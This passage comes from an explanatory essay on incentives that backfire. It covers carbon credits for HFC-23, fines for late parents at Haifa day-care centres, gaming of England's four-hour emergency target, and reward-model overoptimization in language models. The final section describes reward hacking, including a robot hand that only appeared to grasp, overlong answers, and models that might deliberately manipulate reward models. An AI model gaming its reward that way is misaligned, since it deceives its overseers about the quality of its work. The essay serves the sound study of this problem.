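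The CDM projects were therefore not clearly worse for the climate than having no scheme. The Russian projects probably were worse for every tonne of waste made only to be destroyed, because the credits let buyers emit more without any real cut in emissions elsewhere. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) estimate in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that Joint Implementation as a whole may have raised emissions by about 600 million tonnes compared with countries meeting their limits at home, but this figure covers many kinds of project besides HFC-23.

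The case against the CDM is much stronger if the alternative is to pay factories only what destruction costs. Wara cites an estimate of about $31 million a year for destroying all the HFC-23 in developing countries. The 19 projects expected to earn nearly 82 million credits a year, which at €10 each would cost buyers about €820 million. Most of the difference is a transfer to factories and the Chinese government, so it is not in itself a cost to society. But this surplus made extra waste profitable, and the same money could have paid for other reductions.

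Wara, Calel, and Munnings and colleagues all discuss paying for HFC-23 destruction through a fund like the one that already helps developing countries phase out ozone-damaging chemicals. Its main drawback is that contributors get no credits in return, so governments may be reluctant to pay. It would also need the CDM's inspections, in which an outside auditor had to certify each reduction before the factory received any credits.

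## Fines for late parents at Israeli day-care centres

In 1998, six private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. This is the opposite of what an economist would predict, whereas the chemical factories responded to money in the predicted direction, but too strongly.

### Why economists would charge for lateness

A parent who arrives after closing time makes a teacher wait. If lateness is free, he may come late even when the extra time is worth less to him than to her. The standard economic remedy is to charge him what the wait costs her. If that is 10 shekels, a parent who would gain 15 shekels by staying at work will pay and come late, while one who would gain 5 will come on time.

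This remedy is easy to apply at day-care centres, because a teacher waiting with a child always knows whose parent is late. Economists would expect a fine to reduce lateness somewhat if nothing else changed, even if the manager set the wrong amount. Psychologists who study punishment would mostly agree, and would expect lateness to return once the fine ended.

### What happened in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week experiment at ten centres in the same part of the city. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and parents rarely came after 4:30. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded how many parents were late. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The owner added the fines to the monthly bill and kept the money.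 At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The other four centres had no fine at any point in the experiment.

Averages calculated from the weekly counts show what happened:

| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
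| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled within about two months and stayed at that level after the fine ended. Most parents were still punctual. Assuming every child attended five days a week, late pickups rose from about 5% of all pickups to about 11%.

Ten centres is a small sample, but the difference between the groups is clear. Weekly late arrivals rose by at least five at every centre with the fine and by less than one at every centre without it. If the fine had made no difference, assigning centres to the groups at random would put all the largest increases in the group with the fine only once in 210 times.

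### Doubts about the data, and a second study

The published paper leaves out a centre that did not fit the pattern. An earlier draft, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), covers seven centres with the fine. At one of them, lateness averaged 6.25 arrivals a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. The published paper reports that two of the original 12 centres had incomplete records, but the draft excluded only one for that reason. Including the missing centre does not change the conclusion, but it makes the effect slightly smaller, with average lateness rising from 7.8 to 14.9 during the fine instead of from 8.0 to 16.4.

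The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein had broader doubts, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that the experiment had happened as described, because Israelis rarely enforce rules. When he asked how the researchers had collected the data, he learned that nobody had checked the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a correspondent, Nick Brown, adds that the number of children at each centre apparently never changed in 20 weeks. A commenter replies that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which may simply be the number enrolled. These are reasons to want better records, but they do not show that the data are wrong.

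Gneezy and Rustichini responded by repeating the experiment. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes ten centres over 18 weeks, six of them with the same 10-shekel fine. This time the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them, and the researchers recorded each family's lateness separately. Lateness rose again at the centres with the fine and did not change significantly at the others. After the fine ended, lateness rose further at the centres that had used it. The families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most.

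The second study makes it less likely that the first result came from a recording error or chance. But the same researchers ran it, so it is not an independent replication, and they never published it in a journal.

Commenters on *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* also discuss an online survey that found the opposite of the field experiment. Respondents read about a day-care centre and said how they would behave, and a fine made them less willing to come late. When the fine ended, their answers returned to where they had started. A similar survey about paying income tax had the same result. However, people may not predict their own behaviour well, especially if they don't like to admit that they would keep a teacher waiting. The survey is weak evidence against the field experiment, though it suggests that most people don't expect a fine to make them come late more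 often.

### Learning that nothing worse would follow

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Their contracts stated the closing time but not what would happen if they missed it, so before the fine, parents could only guess how a manager would react to frequent lateness.

Suppose a parent gains 15 shekels by coming late, and thinks there is a 1% chance each time that the manager will expel his child, which would cost him 2,000 shekels. Being late then costs him 20 shekels on average, so he comes on time. When he reads the notice, he concludes that a fine is the worst the manager will do. Being late now costs him 10 shekels, so he comes late. After the manager cancels the fine, being late costs him nothing, because he still has no reason to fear expulsion.

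This explains why lateness stayed high at the end of the study. It also fits the gradual rise over the first weeks, when parents may have been testing how the managers would react. Its weakness is that a real manager could charge a fine and still expel a child later. Gneezy and Rustichini's formal model excludes this by assuming that an owner who can expel children never fines anyone.

### Turning an obligation into a purchase

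The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents thought they owed the teacher. Before the fine, they may have seen her waiting as a kindness they should not abuse. Afterwards, they may have seen it as a service they could buy as often as they liked. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, compares lateness under the fine to goods like vegetables or ice cream. Economists call it "crowding out" when a financial incentive displaces people's ethical or social reasons for doing something.

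In the example above, guilt rather than fear would deter the parent from being late as much as a 20-shekel charge would, and the fine would replace that guilt with a charge of 10. But the guilt should return when the fine ends, and parents did not become more punctual then. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore have to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that this leaves them with three social norms to explain three facts, which is not ideal.

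A third possibility they mention is that lateness sustains itself once enough parents are late, because one more late parent hardly matters to a teacher who is already waiting for somebody else. If so, late arrivals would cluster on the same days, but the published figures are weekly totals, so we can't tell whether they did.

Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either main explanation. A manager could test between them by announcing, without introducing a fine, that lateness will have no consequences. If parents had been punctual because they feared something worse than a fine, lateness should rise. If they had been punctual out of consideration for the teacher, it should stay low, because the teacher would still be doing them a favour by staying late.

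In a laboratory experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students received 60 shekels for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who earned an additional 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered no extra money. The students faced no punishment, so the result supports the idea that mentioning a payment can itself change how people see a task.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) provides a closer test. Participants were paid in advance to do a tedious job, and anyone who didn't do it left a partner with extra work. Participants faced no fine for failing, a low fine, or a fine proportional to the extra work, and any fine went to the partner. Participants who had scored as considerate on a separate measure worked less when there was a fine, while those who had scored as selfish worked more. These effects cancelled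 out, so all three groups did the same amount of work on average.

When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, considerate participants became more likely to do the job. They could no longer tell themselves that they were compensating the person they had let down. The contract stated the fine in advance, so fear of an unknown punishment can't easily explain this difference. The experiment therefore shows that people can treat a fine as a purchase, but not that parents did so in Haifa, where the money went to the owner rather than to the teacher who waited. According to the 1998 draft, parents who asked were told that the teachers would not be paid more.

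### Whether the extra lateness was efficient

More lateness need not be a worse outcome overall. If parents valued the time more than the staff did, the result was efficient.

In the model in their 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini assumed that a late arrival is worth more to the parent than it costs the owner, and that it costs the owner more than the fine. Suppose it is worth 20 shekels to the parent and costs the owner 15, and the fine is 10. The parent gains 10 shekels after paying the fine, the owner loses 5, and together they gain 5. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore called the outcome after the fine efficient. But this conclusion follows from an assumption they dropped from the published model, and nobody measured how much lateness was worth to parents or how much it burdened the staff.

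If the wait had cost 25 shekels, the same parent would still have paid his 10 and come late, causing a combined loss of 5. His willingness to pay shows only that lateness was worth at least 10 shekels to him. The efficiency defence is therefore certain to hold only if the wait cost no more than the fine.

That is plausible for the weeks when the fine applied. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so half an hour of their time cost at most 10 shekels. One teacher could also wait with several children, so each additional late parent added less to the cost. But a teacher with her own child to collect might have lost far more than a babysitter's wage, and she received none of the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini don't say whether their counts include parents who were less than ten minutes late and so weren't fined.

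The defence is weaker for the last four weeks, when parents no longer paid anything for being late. Their lateness doesn't show how much they valued the time, since a parent could keep a teacher waiting half an hour to finish an errand they could easily have done the next day.

Neither the experiment nor the efficiency defence shows whether the fine left parents and staff better or worse off in total. But the notice said the fine was meant to make parents punctual, and for that purpose it was clearly worse than doing nothing. The evidence for this is better than in the forfeiture and carbon-credit cases, because the centres that introduced the fine were chosen at random. Cancelling the fine did not undo the harm, at least within four weeks, so a manager who tries a small fine may not be able to reverse its effects if it fails.

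### Larger penalties

The centres could instead have charged a larger fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness. They note that many American day-care centres announce a late fee at the start of the year, which is higher than the Israeli fine and rises with the length of the delay. Parents there seem to be late less often, but this is a casual observation, not a measured comparison. The fees also differ in more than size, since American parents know about theirs when they enrol and it does not replace an earlier informal arrangement.

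A charge that rises with the delay has another advantage, because under the flat fine in Haifa a parent who was already 11 minutes late paid nothing more for the next 20 minutes. The 1998 draft suggests that a rising charge would be closer to an efficient contract. People who retell the study sometimes miss that the fine was flat. Rubinstein quotes a fellow economist who described it as a charge for each minute.

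Experiments on stealing give mixed results on whether penalties deter. Hannah Hörisch and Christina Strassmair (2008) let participants take money from one another under varying chances and sizes of punishment. Participants stole more as deterrence became stronger, except when it was very strong. The threat deterred selfish participants, as Becker would predict, but backfired with fair-minded ones. Khadjavi (2014), in *On the Interaction of Deterrence and Emotions*, also studied stealing in the laboratory but found that punishment deterred it, as Becker's theory implies. Neither experiment shows how large a day-care centre's late fee would have to be to deter lateness.

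Incentives can also do lasting damage for reasons that have little to do with guilt. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight experiments in which participants acted as employers and workers. Incentive contracts sometimes reduced voluntary effort even after the incentives ended, much as lateness stayed high in Haifa. But this happened mostly because employers had offered lower wages, not because workers had become less willing to return a favour.

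Outside the laboratory, ordinary fines often do deter. For example, American towns wrote more traffic tickets when they were short of money, and the extra tickets reduced accidents. Drivers probably never saw being allowed to speed as a favour from the police, and most already know what a ticket costs. A traffic fine therefore displaces little goodwill and gives drivers little new information about the penalty, whereas a small fine in Haifa could displace parents' goodwill and show them how small the penalty for lateness was.

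## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. They faced much larger penalties for lateness than the parents in Haifa did, and they moved patients through faster, though partly by gaming the measure. The percentage was a proxy for prompt and safe care. Some hospitals raised it in ways that wasted money or delayed other patients, but the most detailed study of the target suggests that the policy saved lives.

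### The rule and its penalties

The government announced the target in 2000, among other pledges to shorten waits in the National Health Service (NHS). The four-hour limit applies to the whole visit, including examination and treatment, rather than just the wait to see a doctor. Andrew Lansley wanted to abolish the target when he became health secretary in 2010, but settled for lowering the required share to 95%.

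*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that fell below 95% in any week of 2011–12 had to pay about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours. Hospitals received an average of only about $140 for treating an emergency patient. A hospital with 2,000 patients a week would pay nothing if 100 of them stayed too long, but about $30,300 if 101 did. Managers who kept missing the target were also likely to lose their jobs. Many departments installed computer systems that warned doctors when a patient was approaching the limit.

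### How hospitals gamed the target

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the wider system of English health targets as "targets and terror", because the government published hospitals' ratings and managers could be sacked for bad ones. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming.

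In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients who answered a survey said they had. People may remember an unpleasant wait as longer than it was, but 19 percentage points seems a large difference for that to explain.

Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals improved their figures. Departures peaked at four hours, which suggests that staff hurried patients out just before the deadline. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them in time. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

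Some of these tactics did much more harm than others. Extra staff help everyone who comes in that week, even if they make the hospital look better than it usually is. A queue of ambulances can harm people who never reach the hospital, because the waiting crews can't answer other calls. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report that blamed a two-hour ambulance delay for a teenage boy's death.

Gaming another health target caused clear harm. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards it. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

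Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the figures and the evidence came from scattered inquiries. They concluded that the reported improvements might be genuine or might be offset by worse care elsewhere. Bevan later took a more favourable view in a *BMJ* debate, arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had brought real improvements in care.

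One reason to agree with him is a comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments did not use the same ratings and sanctions. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, according to official figures. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. But this comparison relies on hospitals' own records and doesn't cover emergency care.

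### Estimating what would have happened without the deadline

Gruber and colleagues could not compare emergency departments in the same way because the target applied to every English hospital at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on emergency waits before 2004. They instead used the peak in departures in records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

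The number of patients leaving jumps just before the four-hour mark and falls sharply after it. Data from a large hospital in California show no such spike. Gruber and colleagues assumed that the deadline affected only visits lasting between 180 and 400 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers outside this range and used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each point within the range without the deadline. The surplus of patients before four hours should equal the shortfall afterwards, so they chose the 400-minute limit to make the two equal.

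By this estimate, the deadline shortened visits within the affected range by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. For patients who left within four hours only because of the deadline, the average reduction was 59 minutes. Across all patients, it was 7 minutes.

Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody has altered them, and concluded that staff had probably misrecorded fewer than 1% of visits. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, though they could easily have met it by falsifying a few more records. This is good evidence that most of the spike was real in those years, but hospitals may have been less honest in 2004.

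Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without a deadline, 1,000 patients would leave in the fourth hour and 2% of them would die within a month. Another 500 would leave later, and 5% of them would die within a month. If the deadline moves all 500 into the fourth hour without affecting anyone's health, 1,500 patients will leave in that hour and 45 of them will die, a rate of 3%. The rate has risen from 2% only because the mix of patients has changed. If the actual number of deaths is 39, the deadline has prevented six.

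Gruber and colleagues made this adjustment for treatment and costs as well as deaths. Their results for patients who left in the hour before the deadline are below, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors:

| Outcome | Expected without the deadline | Effect of the deadline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 37.9% | +4.6 points | +3.0 to +6.2 points |
| Tests per patient | 2.37 | +0.11 | +0.01 to +0.20 |
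| Cost over 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 | +$61 to +$196 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 2.9% | 14% fewer | 10% to 18% fewer |
| Deaths within 90 days | 4.8% | 8% fewer | 4% to 12% fewer |
| Deaths within a year | 9.0% | 3% fewer | 6% fewer to 0.2% more |

The peer-reviewed version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same reductions of 21 minutes and 14%.

About four fewer patients in every 1,000 had died after a month, and about three fewer after a year. Most of the people saved in the first month may therefore still have been alive a year later, but the one-year estimate is too uncertain to be sure, since its range includes no effect. The benefit seems to shrink quickly as a share of all deaths, mostly because the total number of deaths grows over the year.

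The increase in admissions looks like gaming. The additional admissions did not clearly increase procedures or days in hospital, so Gruber and colleagues suspect that many were "placeholders" that stopped the four-hour clock. They estimate the cost of an additional year of life at about $43,000, assuming each person saved lives only one more year and incurs no further costs. This is just above their British benchmark of $28,000 to $42,000. But the $43,000 is what the government paid hospitals. If a placeholder admission used little care, much of the payment was a transfer and the cost to society was lower.

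### Doubts about the fall in deaths

The ranges in the table account for chance but not for mistaken assumptions. The most important assumption is that staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on how ill the patients were. If staff moved stable patients out before four hours and kept unstable ones longer, the estimate of lives saved by the deadline would include people who were never in much danger.

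Gruber and colleagues tested this by checking characteristics that the deadline could not have changed. The patients whom staff hurried were about as old, and as likely to have come by ambulance, as expected. But they were slightly more likely to be women, and their score for past illnesses was 4% higher than expected. The higher score should make the estimated benefit too small, because sicker patients are more likely to die. A combined prediction of each patient's risk of death showed no clear difference.

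These checks are reassuring but limited. The characteristics in the combined prediction explain only 6% of the variation in deaths, and a doctor at the bedside knows much more than a patient's age, sex and medical history. Gruber and colleagues reply that doctors rarely had much choice, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the deadline at any one time.

They also had to assume that the deadline did not affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to get others out on time, the study's estimates would leave out the harm. When many patients were close to four hours, waits jumped for new arrivals who would probably need three to four hours themselves, but not for those likely to leave sooner. Doctors therefore took time from some patients to meet the deadline for others, but apparently only from patients within the range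 that the study covers.

The effect is also surprisingly large. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients treated in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, or about 1.2 per 100. If the comparison is with patients admitted at around four hours, this is at most 0.6 extra deaths per 100 for each hour of delay. Gruber and colleagues attribute 0.4 fewer deaths per 100 to an average saving of less than half an hour. The two studies cover different patients, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests the true reduction may be smaller than 14%.

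### How gaming and better care can coexist

Nothing changes medically at exactly four hours, but staff who want a patient out by then usually have to start earlier. Gruber and colleagues found that 48% of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, 45% from shortening treatment, and 7% from a faster first assessment. They found no clear reduction in the number of treatments.

Faster care also explains the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, the most serious had the largest reductions in both waiting and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were crowded, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, yet the effect on deaths was about the same. Deaths from strokes and lung disease fell substantially, while deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay seldom affects, did not clearly change. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website,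 the researchers acknowledge that such comparisons do not prove what caused the fall.

Suppose a hospital gets 100 more patients out of its emergency department within four hours by admitting 20 who could have gone home and treating the other 80 faster. An auditor who looked only at the 20 would correctly conclude that the hospital was gaming the target. But if faster treatment saved the life of one of the other 80, most people would probably accept the 20 needless admissions. In the school example, by contrast, the extra hours of test practice that raised the score also displaced reading that pupils needed.

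Gruber and colleagues suggest two reasons why doctors might not work at the right speed without a deadline. Doctors may not always act fully in their patients' interests, or may not know which patients need treatment quickly. A rule that speeds up everyone's care also speeds it up for people with a stroke or blood poisoning that nobody has yet diagnosed.

Bevan and Hood's evidence still matters because some of the harm they describe would not appear in the later study. Hospitals record an arrival when a patient enters the department, so time spent in an ambulance outside doesn't count. The data also exclude patients whose operations a hospital cancelled. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target saved 17,800 people in 2012–13, where "saved" means they survived at least 30 days. Even if the true figure were only a quarter of that, gaming would have had to kill about two people a month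 per department, across 184 departments, to cancel the benefit. The inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite found nothing on that scale, though nobody looked systematically.

The target was therefore probably better than no deadline for the same hospitals, staff and equipment, at least while most hospitals were close to meeting it. The study does not compare the target with the years before 2004, when hospitals also had fewer staff and older computer systems. It also can't show whether a different rule, such as shorter limits for the most urgent patients, would have saved more lives.

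### Performance since 2013

Hospitals have since fallen far below the target. *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (September 2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that the NHS last met it in 2013–14, when 95.7% of visits took four hours or less. The figure fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered only to 74.9% in 2025–26. The formal standard is still 95%, but since 2023 NHS England has set lower interim targets, most recently 85% by 2028–29. LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* (2026) gives 74.4% for September 2026, down from 75.0% in August.

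The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* reports that the share of patients who spend 12 hours or more in emergency departments has tripled since before the pandemic. It cites an Office for National Statistics analysis suggesting that these patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as patients who wait two hours. The delay may cause only part of this difference, because people who need a hospital bed tend to be sicker and to stay longer in the department.

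A shortage of free beds limits what any deadline can achieve. In September 2026, 94.9% of adult acute beds were occupied, according to NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026), and more than 13,600 patients a day were in hospital despite being well enough to leave. Emergency staff can decide faster that someone needs a bed, but they can't move the patient until a ward has one free.

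The four-hour target also gives hospitals little reason to hurry once a patient has missed it, since a visit of five hours and one of 15 count the same. This mattered less when 95% of patients left on time, but about a quarter now stay longer than four hours. A manager who cares only about the percentage who leave on time would put a patient at three hours and 50 minutes ahead of one who has waited 11 hours.

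## Language models optimised against a learned reward

Doctors working to the four-hour target could still see how ill a patient was, whereas the software that trains a language model receives only a score. Developers often get that score from a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. Using a reward model is much cheaper than paying someone to read every answer, but optimising the score too far can make the answers worse.

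### Training a reward model on human choices

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they choose. They then train a reward model on many thousands of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number.

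The standard training method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that someone prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible under this formula. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them.

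The score can mislead because people sometimes choose the wrong answer, or because the reward model predicts their choices badly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also points out that reducing many qualities to one number loses information, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge, which makes comparisons easier to collect, but the reward model then inherits the judge's biases.

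### Picking the best answer or retraining the model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Best-of-100 takes about 100 times as much computing for every prompt as writing a single answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model instead. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the language model tends to produce high-scoring answers on the first attempt.

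Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take each answer the new model might give and ask how many times more likely that answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, weighted by how often the new model gives each answer. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new model's, then

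D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Σ means adding up over all possible answers, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model says "yes" and "no" equally often before training, and says "yes" 90% of the time after. The divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if training had changed nothing.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest value of

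average reward − w × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. With a w of zero, only the score matters, while a very large w keeps the model almost where it started.

Best-of-n sampling also moves the answers away from those the model would normally give. The usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two answers and 3.6 for 100. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, a model that gives the same answer every time has a divergence of zero for any n.

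### A larger model in place of people

To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers have to compare the reward model's scores with true quality many times, and paying people for that many judgements would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and they defined its scores as the true reward.

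Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, a simple curve described the gold score well:

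R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. α is the rate at which the gain grows at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
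|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Sampling more than 147 answers gives a worse result than stopping at 147. But even 60,000 answers give a better result than taking the model's first answer, and the result becomes worse than that only after about 24 million. No developer would sample that many answers to one prompt, so oversampling with these values would waste a lot of computing but would still be better than taking the first answer. The curve is also fairly flat near its peak, and any n between about 17 and 2,800 keeps at least 90% of the maximum gain.

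Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for samples of up to 60,000. The predictions matched the results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted to results already known.

For reinforcement learning, they found a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This curve also rises and falls, but the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach the same gain and to lose it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a misleading way to compare methods, though it is useful for tracking a single one.

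Larger reward models did better, and α and β changed smoothly with their size. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Optimising a larger language model did not make reward hacking noticeably worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This fits poorly with the view of Wang and colleagues that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do, might not follow these curves.

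A more basic weakness is that the experiments use a gold model in place of people. They measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model's choices, but not how far people's choices depart from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball and learned only to look as if it were grasping it. If people's approval had been the true reward in that experiment, the hand would have counted as a success.

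### Which errors cause a fall

All reward models make errors, but some of these errors are harmless. Wahi gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. The best answer still gets the highest score, so best-of-n sampling never makes the result worse, however large the error.

Random errors are more costly. Suppose the true values of answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward model adds an error that is also normally distributed and has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is then a fixed share of the gain in the score:

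true gain = gain in score × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values, or how much they differ from one another, and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal, half of the apparent gain is real.

For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the highest-scoring of 100 answers is chosen. Its score will be about 3.5 points above average, but its true value will be only about 1.8 points above average, because the other half of the gain in score is error. Choosing by true value would gain 2.5 points, so choosing by score achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. Sampling more answers still improves the true value. This would remain so if the errors had nine times the variance, though only a tenth of the apparent gain would then be real. The gold scores in the experiments did fall, so errors of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

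Heavy-tailed errors, in which enormous values are fairly common, can eliminate the gain, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law model. But if the errors are unrelated to quality, the selected answers can't be worse on average than answers picked at random, because a good answer always needs less luck than a bad one to pass the cut-off.

The result becomes worse than doing nothing only if the errors favour bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an extreme case in which the true value is never negative and averages 1, and options with lower true values tend to have larger errors in their favour. In one version, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Making enormous errors rarer makes the average fall towards zero faster. In a version with rarer extremes, the average at the same cut-off is about 0.000001, because an error large enough to pass the cut-off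 is so unusual that it occurs almost only with the very worst options.

Normally distributed errors can do this too if they are large enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi use a formula that also contains C, the covariance between true values and errors. C is negative if worse answers tend to get more generous errors. Each additional point of score then changes the expected true value by

(V + C) / (V + E + 2C)

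With V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, the fraction equals −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter of a point for every point gained on the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result assumes that errors vary less than true values do, in which case the numerator can't be negative.

However, an error that favours bad answers is not always harmful. With V = 1, E = 0.25 and C = −0.2, each extra point of score corresponds to 0.94 extra points of true value, compared with 0.8 if the errors were unrelated to quality. Small errors of this kind narrow the score gap between good and bad answers but mostly leave the good ones ahead, so a one-point lead in score means a larger lead in quality.

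Gao and colleagues think their gold scores fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those they had trained the proxies on. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the training data, perhaps because the short ones left things out. The reward model may then give higher scores to longer answers without limit. This error is harmless at first, but as optimisation continues, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning will produce longer answers, until the additional text only wastes the reader's time. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

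Larger reward models also had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if they made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar answers. But Gao and colleagues did not measure those mistakes directly, so the explanation remains an interpretation of the curves.

### Whether a fall is inevitable

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because a reward model always differs from what its developers want and the difference is harmless only under narrow conditions. The gold-model experiments support this argument to some extent, since over-optimisation occurred with both methods. But the conditions for a lasting gain are not very narrow, since the errors need only be moderate and unrelated to quality. It is doubtful, though, whether a reward model's errors stay unrelated to quality once optimisation starts to select for them.

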